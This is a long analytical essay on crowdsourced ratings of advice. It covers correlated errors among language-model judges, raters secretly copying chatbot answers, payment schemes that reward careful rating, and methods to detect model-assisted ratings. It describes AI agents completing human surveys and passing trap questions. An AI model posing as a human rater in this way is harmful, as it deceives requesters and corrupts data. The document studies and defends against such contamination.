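Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to about three independent raters (20/6.7). Recruiting more raters with the same correlation barely helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

A correlation close to 0.3 would arise if 11 of the 20 raters copied the same model and the other nine made independent errors. If only six copied it, the panel would be worth eight independent raters. The 14 careful raters would be worth 14 on their own, so the requester would do better to discard the copied ratings. This assumes that the model's errors are as large as a person's. Keeping the copied ratings would make the average more accurate if the variance of the model's error were less than about 40 per cent of a person's.

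Raters who use different chatbots don't necessarily supply independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two replies in a test with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies, each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

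*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on this and two similar tasks. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that replacing human answers with models' answers loses information even when several different models are used.

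Ignoring shared errors also makes a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues analysed the votes of their ten weaker judges in two ways, first treating every vote as independent and then counting each pair of replies only once. For one category of prompts, 28 per cent of resampled panels showed a statistically significant difference only under the first method. For mathematics, no more than 2 per cent did. Likewise, 20 ratings on each of 50 dilemmas may not amount to 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.

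### A model's advice, judged by the model

The test becomes circular when raters copy their answers from the model whose advice they are judging. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model advises people as well as a newspaper columnist does, and careful raters are evenly divided. If 30 per cent of the panel copies the model's choice of the wiser answer, and the model picks its own answer 90 per cent of the time, its advice wins 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62 per cent of comparisons. The developer would report that people preferred the model's advice, although the whole lead came from the copied ratings.

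Training on such ratings carries the error into the next model. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the reward model scores A about 0.41 points above B. If 30 per cent of raters instead copy a model that picks B, A's share falls to 42 per cent and the reward model scores B about 0.32 points above A. The developer then trains the new model towards replies that the old one already favoured, while believing that the ratings came from people.

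One comparison suggests that models may agree more with each other when a model supplied the labels. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured how closely 13 model judges agreed on three datasets. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on the two datasets that people had labelled, and 0.71 on the one whose reference labels came from GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to models having learned from similar scoring standards. However, the datasets also contain different material, which may explain part of the difference.

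A requester can use a small set of trustworthy human ratings to estimate and correct a model's bias. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the model acting as judge is no more capable than the model under test, such corrections can at best halve the number of trustworthy labels needed. For wisdom ratings, the requester must also first know which ratings crowdworkers made without a language model.

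### What visible suggestions did to people's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's apparent performance improves when its suggestions influence the people who judge it. They paid 410 people on Prolific $12 an hour to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from New York discussions about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. Participants read each excerpt and ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five ticked it.

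A control group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. Another group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Everyone who saw suggestions could reject them.

The majority applied 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when people saw no suggestions, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they did, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8 per cent to 38 per cent when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

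The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4's average score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from changing which labels counted as correct. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the truth, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against unaided people.

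The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions in the control group's labels, with four cases. In the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's list, it had 19 cases and tied for second place. A health department reading the assisted labels would have formed a different idea of why people get vaccinated.

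In this experiment, the researchers supplied the suggestions and told participants they could use them, whereas a rater who secretly consults a chatbot chooses when to ask, what to ask and how much of the answer to submit. A concealed user might copy more of the answer. But everyone in the assisted groups saw suggestions, while concealed users may be a small minority of a panel, so their effect on the pooled result could be much smaller. The experiment is better evidence of how strongly people follow a plausible answer than of how much hidden use distorts a typical dataset.

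Laziness does not seem to be the main explanation either. Participants who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt than the control group, partly because they answered an extra question about the suggestions. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group and reported more confidence in their work. A wisdom rater who asks a chatbot for a second opinion might therefore think carefully, feel more confident and still move towards the model's view.

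The study does not show that the assisted labels were worse. Untrained people may overlook themes, and GPT-4 may have pointed out real ones they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that anyone who treats the higher agreement among assisted raters as a sign of reliability must be confident that the model understands the labels better than people do. Their labels came with written definitions, but most advice ratings don't define "wise" or "useful", which would make that confidence even harder to justify.

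### Could copying make the scores better?

People's ratings are noisy, and a model's may be less so. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available reason to think that some contamination could improve ratings. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. In one part, which resembles advice-giving, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, and the assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the user.

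The researchers asked 468 people on Prolific and OpenAI's o3 model to judge the same 900 assistant replies. Each reply received about five human judgments. People had materials as close as possible to the model's and had to explain the problems they found. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.320 between each person and the average of the others. When the researchers read cases in which o3 and the people disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

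On these figures, replacing a few hurried individual scores with o3's could bring a small panel closer to the average of a large one. It might also bring the panel closer to the truth, if the model's errors are small enough to make up for the loss of independent opinions. Results from Hossain and colleagues show that this can happen. The majority vote of their three leading models was correct in 93 per cent of cases, against 60 per cent for the ten weaker judges, although the ten amounted to more independent opinions. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the three leading models did no better than five of the weaker ones (68 against 69 per cent).

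Agreement with the average person is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. In the first section's model of a score, suppose that wisdom, the shared surface cue and individual noise have variances of 1, 3 and 4. A judge that responds only to the surface cue would have a correlation of 0.79 with the average of five people, while one person's correlation with the average of the other four would be 0.63. The judge would match the panel better than the panel's members do, even though the judge's scores would be unrelated to wisdom and each person's would have a correlation of 0.35 with it. A judge that responds to both wisdom and the cue would also match the panel well, so a high correlation with the average doesn't show that a judge responds to wisdom.

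Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth about how an assistant should behave, and they encourage further studies with experts. Their judges deducted points for specified faults, which is closer to the Berlin procedure than to asking people how useful some advice seems.

### What the ratings are for

Whether copying a model's ratings does harm depends on why the requester wanted human raters. If the aim is to predict what the average user will like, a model that predicts this well is a reasonable substitute for some raters, as it was for the film ratings. Even then, the requester gains little by getting the model's ratings through crowdworkers. The requester could query the model once, for a fraction of the price, and would know which scores came from it.

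A developer may instead want people to supply judgment that its model lacks, such as noticing when a comforting reply ignores a fact that should change the advice. There is some evidence that models still lack such judgment. *EuroExec* (2026) reports that leading models performed worse than experts on decision tasks for European executives, and concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. Business decisions only partly resemble personal ones, and the study tested only one model as a judge. But if a model's advice is poor because it overlooked something, a rater who asks the same model is likely to overlook it too.

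The example of careful raters from the section on time limits shows what the developer would lose. Each rater picks the wiser of two replies 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven raters decides. Suppose some of the eleven copy the model, which picks the wiser reply 90 per cent of the time.

| Raters copying the model, out of 11 | Majority correct when the model is right | Majority correct when the model is wrong | Majority correct overall |
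|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | over 99% | 68% | 96% |
| 5 | over 99% | 18% | 92% |

With three copies, the panel's error rate on the pairs the model gets wrong rises from 3 per cent to 32 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the panel does slightly better on the many pairs the model gets right. A developer who hired people to catch the model's mistakes would lose much of what it paid for, and would barely see the loss in overall accuracy.

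## Payment schemes that reward careful ratings without an answer key

A careless or copied rating usually earns the same fee as a careful one because the requester has no correct answer to compare it with. The requester can still pay for signs that tend to accompany care, such as time spent on the item, correct answers to a few easy questions, agreement with other raters, or closeness to the ratings of people who had more time to think. Paying for time spent is the simplest of these schemes because it only requires timing the raters, while the last is the most demanding because it requires a second panel.

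### Paying for minutes

Under hourly pay with a minimum time, the requester pays for the minutes a rater spends, usually up to a limit, and won't accept an answer until the minimum has passed. For a 300-word dilemma and two replies of the same length, the minimum might be five minutes. A rater who decides after one minute can't move on early to collect another fee, which removes the piece rate's incentive to rush. Slow readers and people who want to reread the dilemma no longer lose money by taking longer.

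But the scheme can't ensure attention, because raters can do other things until the minimum time is up, as workers in the survey by Huang and colleagues do. At $12 an hour, a five-minute item pays $1. A rater who decides after 20 seconds and spends the remaining four minutes and 40 seconds on another job at the same rate earns $1.93. Software can record whether the browser stays on the page, but not whether the rater is reading it or looking at a phone. Hourly pay lets raters work carefully without losing pay, but the requester needs other evidence of how they used the time.

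### Questions with known answers

Gold questions supply some of that evidence. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models their use as a principal-agent problem, in which a company (the principal) pays a rater (the agent) whose effort it cannot see. In one version of the model, the rater thinks properly about a share θ of the items and guesses on the rest. The company mixes in n gold questions and estimates θ from the answers. It pays every rater a base sum, plus a bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. The rater knows the rules and chooses the θ that gives the greatest benefit after accounting for the effort.

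The company's mistakes in awarding the bonus would become exponentially rarer as n grew if θ were fixed, but raters adjust θ to the test. Suppose each gold question has two options, so that a rater gets (1 + θ)/2 of them right on average, and the bonus requires 80 per cent. With ten gold questions, a rater who thinks about 80 per cent of the items passes 93 per cent of the time. With a hundred, luck matters less, and a rater can think about only 70 per cent of the items and pass just as often.

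The company can raise the threshold, but the test still becomes reliable slowly as gold questions are added. The researchers prove that when the company sets the terms so that the rater chooses the effort the company wants, the variance of the bonus decision falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, and that in some cases no test of this kind does better. At that rate, going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

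Paying separately for each of n gold questions is more efficient, in that the gap between the company's result and the one it could get by observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Four times as many questions cut the gap to a quarter. But the company has less control over the rater's effort. Both results assume that raters dislike risk. A single gold question would be enough for a rater who cared only about average income.

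Under the theory, the answer to a gold question must be certain, since otherwise a thoughtful rater may fail it. The question must also look like an ordinary item, or raters will save their effort for it. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because raters can more easily defeat a small set, for instance by comparing notes.

In one experiment on Prolific, people chose the safer of two replies to each of nine prompts. Two of the prompts were gold questions, which had known answers, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like the other seven. The rest saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to select. People who passed the disguised questions got 92.2 per cent of the other items right, compared with 81.1 per cent for those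 who failed. With the added instruction, the gap was smaller, at 90.3 compared with 83.3 per cent.

Disguised questions may therefore be better at identifying careless raters, but with 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the trial cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The paper cites an earlier study of human-resources tasks in which rewards based on gold questions improved accuracy.

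One of the two gold questions was close to a request for advice. Someone bitter about a breakup asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One reply urged the person not to and suggested talking to friends or a therapist, while the other listed ways to hurt the ex. Almost anyone who reads both will see which is safer, so it is a good gold question but a poor test of wisdom. A rater who reads attentively but can't tell sound advice from well-written platitudes would pass every question like it and earn the same bonus as the best judge.

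Harder gold questions would separate those two raters, but the requester would be less sure of the correct answers. A requester could use pairs on which all the trained Berlin raters agreed, which would reward people for applying the Berlin criteria. A requester could also adapt programmatic gold, a technique that creates new gold questions by altering items people have already labelled. For example, the requester could take a reply that considers the widow Joyce's new business and replace the sentence about it with general encouragement of the same length. A rater who remembers the dilemma has a reason to prefer the original. The requester still has to decide that the sentence matters, and must disguise the pair because two nearly identical replies could reveal that it is a gold question.

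The researchers' way of finding gold questions would be risky for wisdom ratings. They use a reward model to pick the pairs on which it is most certain, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. But a reward model trained on hurried ratings may be most certain when one reply is much longer or more confident, and raters paid a bonus for matching it would learn to follow that cue.

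### Agreement with another rater

Peer prediction uses other raters' answers in place of an answer key. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer to the same item. This encourages them to give the answer they expect from others. Suppose a rater thinks reply A is wiser but expects 70 per cent of the panel to choose the smoother reply B. At $1 per match, the rater can expect to earn an average of 30 cents by answering honestly and 70 cents by choosing B. Two raters who always click on the left-hand reply without reading anything each earn $1 on every item.

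The correlated agreement mechanism removes the reward for answering without reading. Shnayder and colleagues introduced it in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). It extends a scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh that, according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), works for questions with two possible answers. Two raters judge one item in common, and each also judges at least one other item. For the shared item, the payment is

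(1 if their answers match) − (1 if their answers to two different items match).

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) calls the shared item the bonus task and the other two penalty tasks. If two people always click on the left, their answers match on both the bonus task and the penalty tasks, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who clicks at random also averages zero. Two of the careful raters from the section on time limits, who pick the wiser reply 75 per cent of the time, match on 62.5 per cent of bonus tasks and 50 per cent of penalty tasks, so they average 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125.

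When there are more than two possible answers, the requester has to decide which pairs of answers count as a match. Let

Δ(a, b) = P(a and b on the same item) − P(a) × P(b),

where a is one rater's answer and b the other's. The two answers count as a match if Δ(a, b) is positive, meaning that they occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the requester needs to know only which entries are positive and which are negative, not the full distribution of answers. Shnayder and colleagues proved that honest reporting then earns at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than answering without having formed an opinion.

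This way of matching can discard fine distinctions. On a seven-point scale, raters who give a 5 will often be paired with raters who give a 6. If 5 and 6 also match all the same other scores, the mechanism treats them as one answer. Honest raters lose nothing by this, but they earn nothing extra for working out whether the advice deserves a 5 or a 6, which may be the difference between good advice and wise advice. The mechanism pays strictly more for honesty only if no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical.

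The reward for care is also small relative to the noise in payments. Each item pays −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while careful raters earn on average only 0.125 more per item than those who click at random. With one peer per item, a rater would have to judge about 125 items before this advantage reached twice its standard error, which would take more than ten hours at five minutes per item. Comparing each rater with several peers would reduce the noise, but the requester would have to buy more ratings of each item.

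### Answers more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in the journal *Science* in 2004, can score a single item without any penalty tasks. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each possible answer. If x is the actual share choosing an answer and y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, everyone who chose that answer receives an information score of

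ln(x / y).

Suppose all the raters predict that 20 per cent of the panel will call a piece of advice shallow, and 40 per cent do. Those who called it shallow receive ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. The others receive ln(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29, even though they are the majority.

Raters also receive a score for the accuracy of their predictions. If p is a rater's prediction for an answer, this score is the sum of x × ln(p / x) over all the answers, multiplied by a weight α. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. With α = 1, the raters who predicted 20 per cent lose about 0.10.

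Raters can expect to score higher by answering honestly because a rater's own opinion is evidence about what others will think. Suppose raters know that half of all advice is flawed, and that careful readers call flawed advice shallow 60 per cent of the time and sound advice shallow 20 per cent of the time. A rater who finds a reply shallow should think it has a 75 per cent chance of being flawed, and predict that half the panel will call it shallow. A rater who finds it deep should predict that a third will. If everyone else answers honestly, the rater who finds it shallow can expect an information score of 0.11 for saying "shallow" and −0.19 for saying "deep". The rater who finds it deep can expect 0.05 for "deep" and −0.28 for "shallow". Honest answers score higher in both cases, and nobody needs to know whether the reply is flawed to calculate the scores.

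This result holds only if the panel is large and raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, revise them by the rules of probability, try to maximise their expected score and expect others to be honest. In experiments, researchers usually don't explain the formula. They tell participants that an algorithm from MIT can detect truth-telling and that the highest scorers will receive a bonus, so the effect depends on whether participants believe this.

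Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tested the method on a task where they knew the expected distribution of honest answers. Mechanical Turk workers tossed a coin five times in private and received a cent for every head they reported. In the control group, 43 per cent of reported tosses were tails. Among workers who were told about the algorithm and offered a 50-cent bonus for scoring in the top third, 47 per cent were tails, closer to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports.

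The method also made workers report dice rolls more honestly. Workers who could see the score for each option were not significantly more honest about individual rolls than those who knew only that an algorithm was scoring them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from workers believing that the algorithm could detect lies.

Those workers had a financial reason to lie about something they had just seen, which raters of advice seldom have. More often, raters haven't thought enough to form a careful opinion, and they can honestly report a first impression.

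Answers to philosophical questions are closer to wisdom ratings. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, proposed using the Bayesian truth serum for such questions and found that it changed the pattern of answers on four of seven items. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the comparison with 706 people on Prolific, who judged statements about torture, modesty, moral responsibility and other matters on a seven-point scale.

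This time, answers under the truth serum did not differ significantly from those under flat pay on any of the seven items, although one result missed the significance threshold of 0.007 by six millionths. Extra money alone made no significant difference either. The study could have missed small effects. None of the items had an agreed correct answer, so even a clear effect would have shown only that people answered differently.

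Schoenegger and Verheyen also compared the flat-pay group with another group that predicted others' answers alongside their own but had no chance of a bonus. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on one item. This is weak evidence that the prediction question may influence the rating it accompanies. Imagining other people's opinions may lead raters to notice a consideration they had missed, or to move towards the view they expect most people to hold.

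In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people on Prolific how far they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". They expected the truth serum to make people more candid and so raise agreement, but average agreement was lower with the truth serum (about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50) than without it (about 25). Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, did not help.

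Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some of the lower scores may instead have been sincere and come from more careful thought, but the time people took gave no consistent sign of this. A wisdom rater who believes an algorithm is checking for truthfulness might similarly choose whichever advice it seems respectable to prefer.

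### Shared shortcuts and unusual insight

The proofs behind these schemes assume that each rater has one impression of an item and decides what to report. In practice, a rater can choose between judging carefully and relying on a signal that takes little effort to obtain, such as the item's length or a chatbot's verdict.

The table shows average payments per item under correlated agreement for the careful and hurried raters in the earlier example, when the longer reply is wiser in 70 per cent of pairs. Raters in a third group all copy the same language model, which picks the wiser reply 90 per cent of the time.

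| How the rater answers | Peer judges carefully | Peer picks the longer reply | Peer copies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| Picks the longer reply | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.128 |
| Copies the model | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.500 |

A rater who picks the longer reply earns less than a careful one as long as everyone else is careful. But if everyone else picks the longer reply, a careful rater who starts doing the same raises their payment from 0.08 to 0.32 and saves several minutes per item. Copying the accurate model pays better than judging carefully even when everyone else is careful, because the model's answers match a careful peer's more often than another careful person's do. One version of correlated agreement tries to correct for answers that a language model could supply.

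A requester can make it less profitable to choose replies by length by adding gold questions in which the longer reply is plainly worse. Suppose one item in ten is a gold question, which careful raters always get right and hurried raters get right 10 per cent of the time. If the other raters on the panel choose by length, a reward of 2.4 points for each correct gold answer would cancel the extra payment for doing the same. The reward would have to be higher to also offset the time that hurried raters save.

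The truth serum leaves less room for this kind of profit. With α set at 1, the raters' scores add up to zero, and the researchers in these experiments gave bonuses to a fixed share of participants. If the raters all switch to rating by length, their total pay can't rise, but it doesn't fall either, and they finish sooner.

Rewarding agreement can also penalise a rater who notices what others miss. Suppose a dilemma about a marriage contains signs of coercion that an experienced counsellor recognises, but nine raters in ten overlook them and choose the reply that recommends patience. If she chooses the other reply, she averages 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 under correlated agreement, whereas the popular reply would have earned her 0.4. If one item in ten is like this and she earns the usual 0.125 on the rest, answering honestly cuts her average from about 0.15 to 0.07, and the requester would pay its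 best judge less than her colleagues.

The truth serum can reward an expert for an unusual answer if enough other raters choose it too. If 10 per cent of the panel choose her answer and the average prediction was 5 per cent, each of them receives an information score of 0.69. But if only 1 per cent choose it and the average prediction was 2 per cent, she receives −0.69. An expert who knows her view is this rare will expect a better score from reporting the popular one.

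### Paying by a later, slower panel

Instead of relying on hurried peers, a requester could send a random sample of the items to a second panel with more time, training or discussion, and pay the first raters according to how closely they matched its verdicts. Because the requester draws the sample after the first ratings are in, raters cannot recognise these items or save their effort for them. The sampled items work like gold questions whose answers arrive later, and they can include difficult pairs that must be left out of ordinary gold questions.

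Under one possible payment rule, each rater reports the probability p that the later panel will prefer reply A. The requester pays 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if the panel prefers A and 1 − p² dollars if it prefers B. A rater who thinks A has a 70 per cent chance can expect 79 cents for reporting 70 per cent, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Raters therefore earn more by admitting uncertainty than by exaggerating their confidence, and the requester learns which items they found difficult.

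Suppose a panel of five spends 20 minutes on each sampled item, at $30 an hour per person, so each verdict costs $50. If the requester samples 50 items out of 1,000, the panel costs $2,500, or $2.50 for each of the 1,000 items. But only one item in 20 affects a rater's bonus, so the bonus on each sampled item must be 20 times as large to give the same average reward. Raters who dislike risk may prefer a smaller, certain payment, and they may distrust a bonus paid only after the panel has finished.

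The scheme changes the question from which reply is wiser to which reply the panel will prefer. If the panel favours polished advice, raters will learn to favour it too, and a rater whose judgment is better than the panel's still loses money. But raters can now earn more for noticing something that takes time to see, even if most of their hurried peers missed it. The scheme should make the most difference where reflection changes people's choices. Where reflection rarely does, as in the moral dilemmas that Bago and De Neys studied, a quick answer will often earn as much as a careful one.

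None of the experiments described here paid raters according to how closely their ratings matched a later panel's, so the case for doing so rests on incentive theory. The experiment by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea, but an algorithm made the predictions, not paid raters.

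## Detecting and discouraging model-assisted ratings

A payment scheme that rewards agreement can make it profitable to copy a language model. A requester who wants human judgments can ask raters not to use a model, make one harder to use, or check for signs of model use afterwards. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from written answers, and much of it has little bearing on raters who only click on a score.

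### Requests and obstacles

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved their summarization task from Mechanical Turk to Prolific in July 2023. They first gave it to 168 workers with no instructions about language models. Using a classifier like the one in their earlier study, they estimated that 33 per cent of the summaries came from a model (confidence interval 26 to 40 per cent). Two other ways of combining the classifier's probabilities gave 35 per cent.

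Later that month the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the job. Workers received no request about AI, an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words, or a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that they would be monitored. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates of model use were as follows.

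| | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle reduced estimated language-model use from 27.6 to about 16 per cent. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the figures for individual versions are imprecise. Across all nine versions, the direct request and each obstacle significantly reduced use, while the indirect request made no clear difference.

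Among workers who saw ordinary text, the direct request cut admitted use from 15.8 to 3.0 per cent, but the classifier's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 per cent. A ban may therefore make people hide their use of a model more than it makes them stop, as Veselovsky and colleagues also warn. Their questionnaire promised that an admission would not affect anyone's pay or account, but only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of model use admitted it. Another 31 workers without those signs also admitted it.

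The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model were much more alike, with an average overlap in wording of 45.6 per cent between summaries of the same abstract, against 27.1 per cent for the human ones. They also kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40 against 31 per cent), so they were probably better summaries. This may suit a requester who only wants a good summary, but a requester studying how different people weigh loyalty against honesty would lose the differences between them.

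Bans can also affect people who would never have used a model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the 2025 Communications of the ACM version of the study, reports that the direct request reduced keyword retention by 5.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. A rater who has read a similar warning might avoid quoting the advice when explaining a score, even though quoting it would be the best evidence of having read it.

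Discouraging crowdworkers from using a language model doesn't guarantee that they will work carefully. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in their survey on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used a model, against 83.7 per cent on the ordinary version. The two estimates rest on different evidence, because the researchers could no longer count pasting as a sign of model use. But 29 per cent of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. The equivalent on a rating form is a random click, which distorts a comparison less than a copied answer does. The requester might therefore still be better off, but would have no more human judgment than before.

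Asking for unassisted answers also deters some automated agents. In Xu and Malkin's trials, three commercial agents completed the ordinary survey in 38 of 90 attempts and the version that included this request in 7 of 90. In all seven, the agent chose the option saying that it could not guarantee to work without AI. The request adds one sentence to a survey, so it is worth including even though its effect on people is uncertain.

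### Written reasons, pasting and timing

A requester who asked raters for written reasons can check them afterwards with a text classifier, which looks for statistical patterns in wording. In validation, more than 99 per cent of the texts that Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier flagged came from a model, and it found at least 96.5 per cent of the model-written texts. But its training data were summaries of the same kind as the validation texts. It disagreed with GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, on about one in seven of the 720 new summaries, and nobody knows which was right.

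A sentence or two explaining a score gives a classifier less text to analyze. Xu and Malkin had two researchers read the survey answers instead. The readers cleared 11 participants whom the rules on pasting and self-reports had flagged, and suspected 6 whom the rules had not. Most of those 6, who were false positives by the rules' standard, were on Prolific, where honest participants tended to write better answers. The readers did fairly well, but Xu and Malkin expect them to do so only while people submit a model's prose without disguising it.

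A clean result from a detector also applies only to the text it checked. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal judgment, used the detector Pangram to check all 456 comments that participants had chosen to write, and Pangram classed every one as human. That is reassuring about the comments, but it doesn't show whether participants used a model for their other answers, for which they only had to choose an option.

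Few researchers rely on automated detectors. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of 100 respondents, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and only five of those used detection software. About one in seven kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

Software on the page can record behaviour as well as text. Rilla and colleagues list the time between keystrokes, how long a person holds each key, backspacing, mouse movements, window switches, and attempts to copy or paste. Most of these behaviours also have innocent explanations. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31 per cent of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so their rules required a more specific pattern.

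Window switching was a poor indicator of language-model use. A rule that flagged participants who switched at least as often as there were open questions classified 79.9 per cent of participants correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been correct for 77 per cent, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspected of using a model. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used one, so they counted a classification as correct if it agreed with the pasting and self-report rules.

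Completion time is also an unreliable sign of model use. Veselovsky and colleagues found that people who admitted using a model finished in 22 per cent less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. A rater who consults a chatbot may therefore be among the slowest on the panel, and a minimum completion time would not catch them.

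Most of these methods need typing or text, and a rater who gives only a score produces neither. The page can still record whether the rater copies the dilemma. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) tracked copying in a task close to rating advice, in which participants labelled posts about people's well-being. The instructions prohibited AI, the site blocked known agent software, and the researchers discarded any label for which the participant had selected and copied text. Discarding single labels keeps the rest of a person's work, but it also loses the label of someone who copied an unfamiliar word to look it up.

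### Trap questions

Careful people are likely to answer a trap question differently from careless or automated respondents. The traditional kind tells the reader which option to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* included three of these in each batch of 30 items, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. Such traps still catch people who aren't reading, but Westwood's agent passed nearly all the traps it was given. Lin's review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that researchers can no longer take careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

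Xu and Malkin learned more from open questions. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants, who more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41 per cent of the suspected users answered in more than one word, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. These differences between the groups are clear, but they are weak evidence about any one person, because 30 suspected users did not name a scientist and people can name one without using a model.

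Asking respondents whether they used AI worked well with the commercial agents in Xu and Malkin's trials, which answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. People were less forthcoming. Nobody on Prolific admitted using a model, although the pasting rules had flagged five participants there. On Mechanical Turk, 39 per cent said they had used one, some perhaps because they were clicking at random.

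Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory in *Mission Possible*. According to *Generative Gap Filling*, 98 per cent of the Prolific participants passed a video-based check, while agents passed it in 17 per cent of 240 runs. The check is a good test of whether a person is present, but it can't show where that person's opinion of the advice came from, because someone can watch the video and then ask a chatbot about the dilemma.

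### Patterns in the scores

A single score reveals little about whether a rater used a model, but a batch of scores may show a pattern in how they vary with the rated texts. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses only the scores and the texts. It measures features of each text, such as length, complexity and hedging, and learns how human and model scores relate to them. If models give higher scores to complicated answers than people do, a batch of scores that rises with complexity is suspicious.

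The dataset of theirs closest to a comparison of advice contains preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63.9 per cent with one judgment and 85.0 per cent with sixteen from the same source. Ordinary text classifiers scored between 51 and 55 per cent with groups of four judgments, and giving them the rated texts as well did not help.

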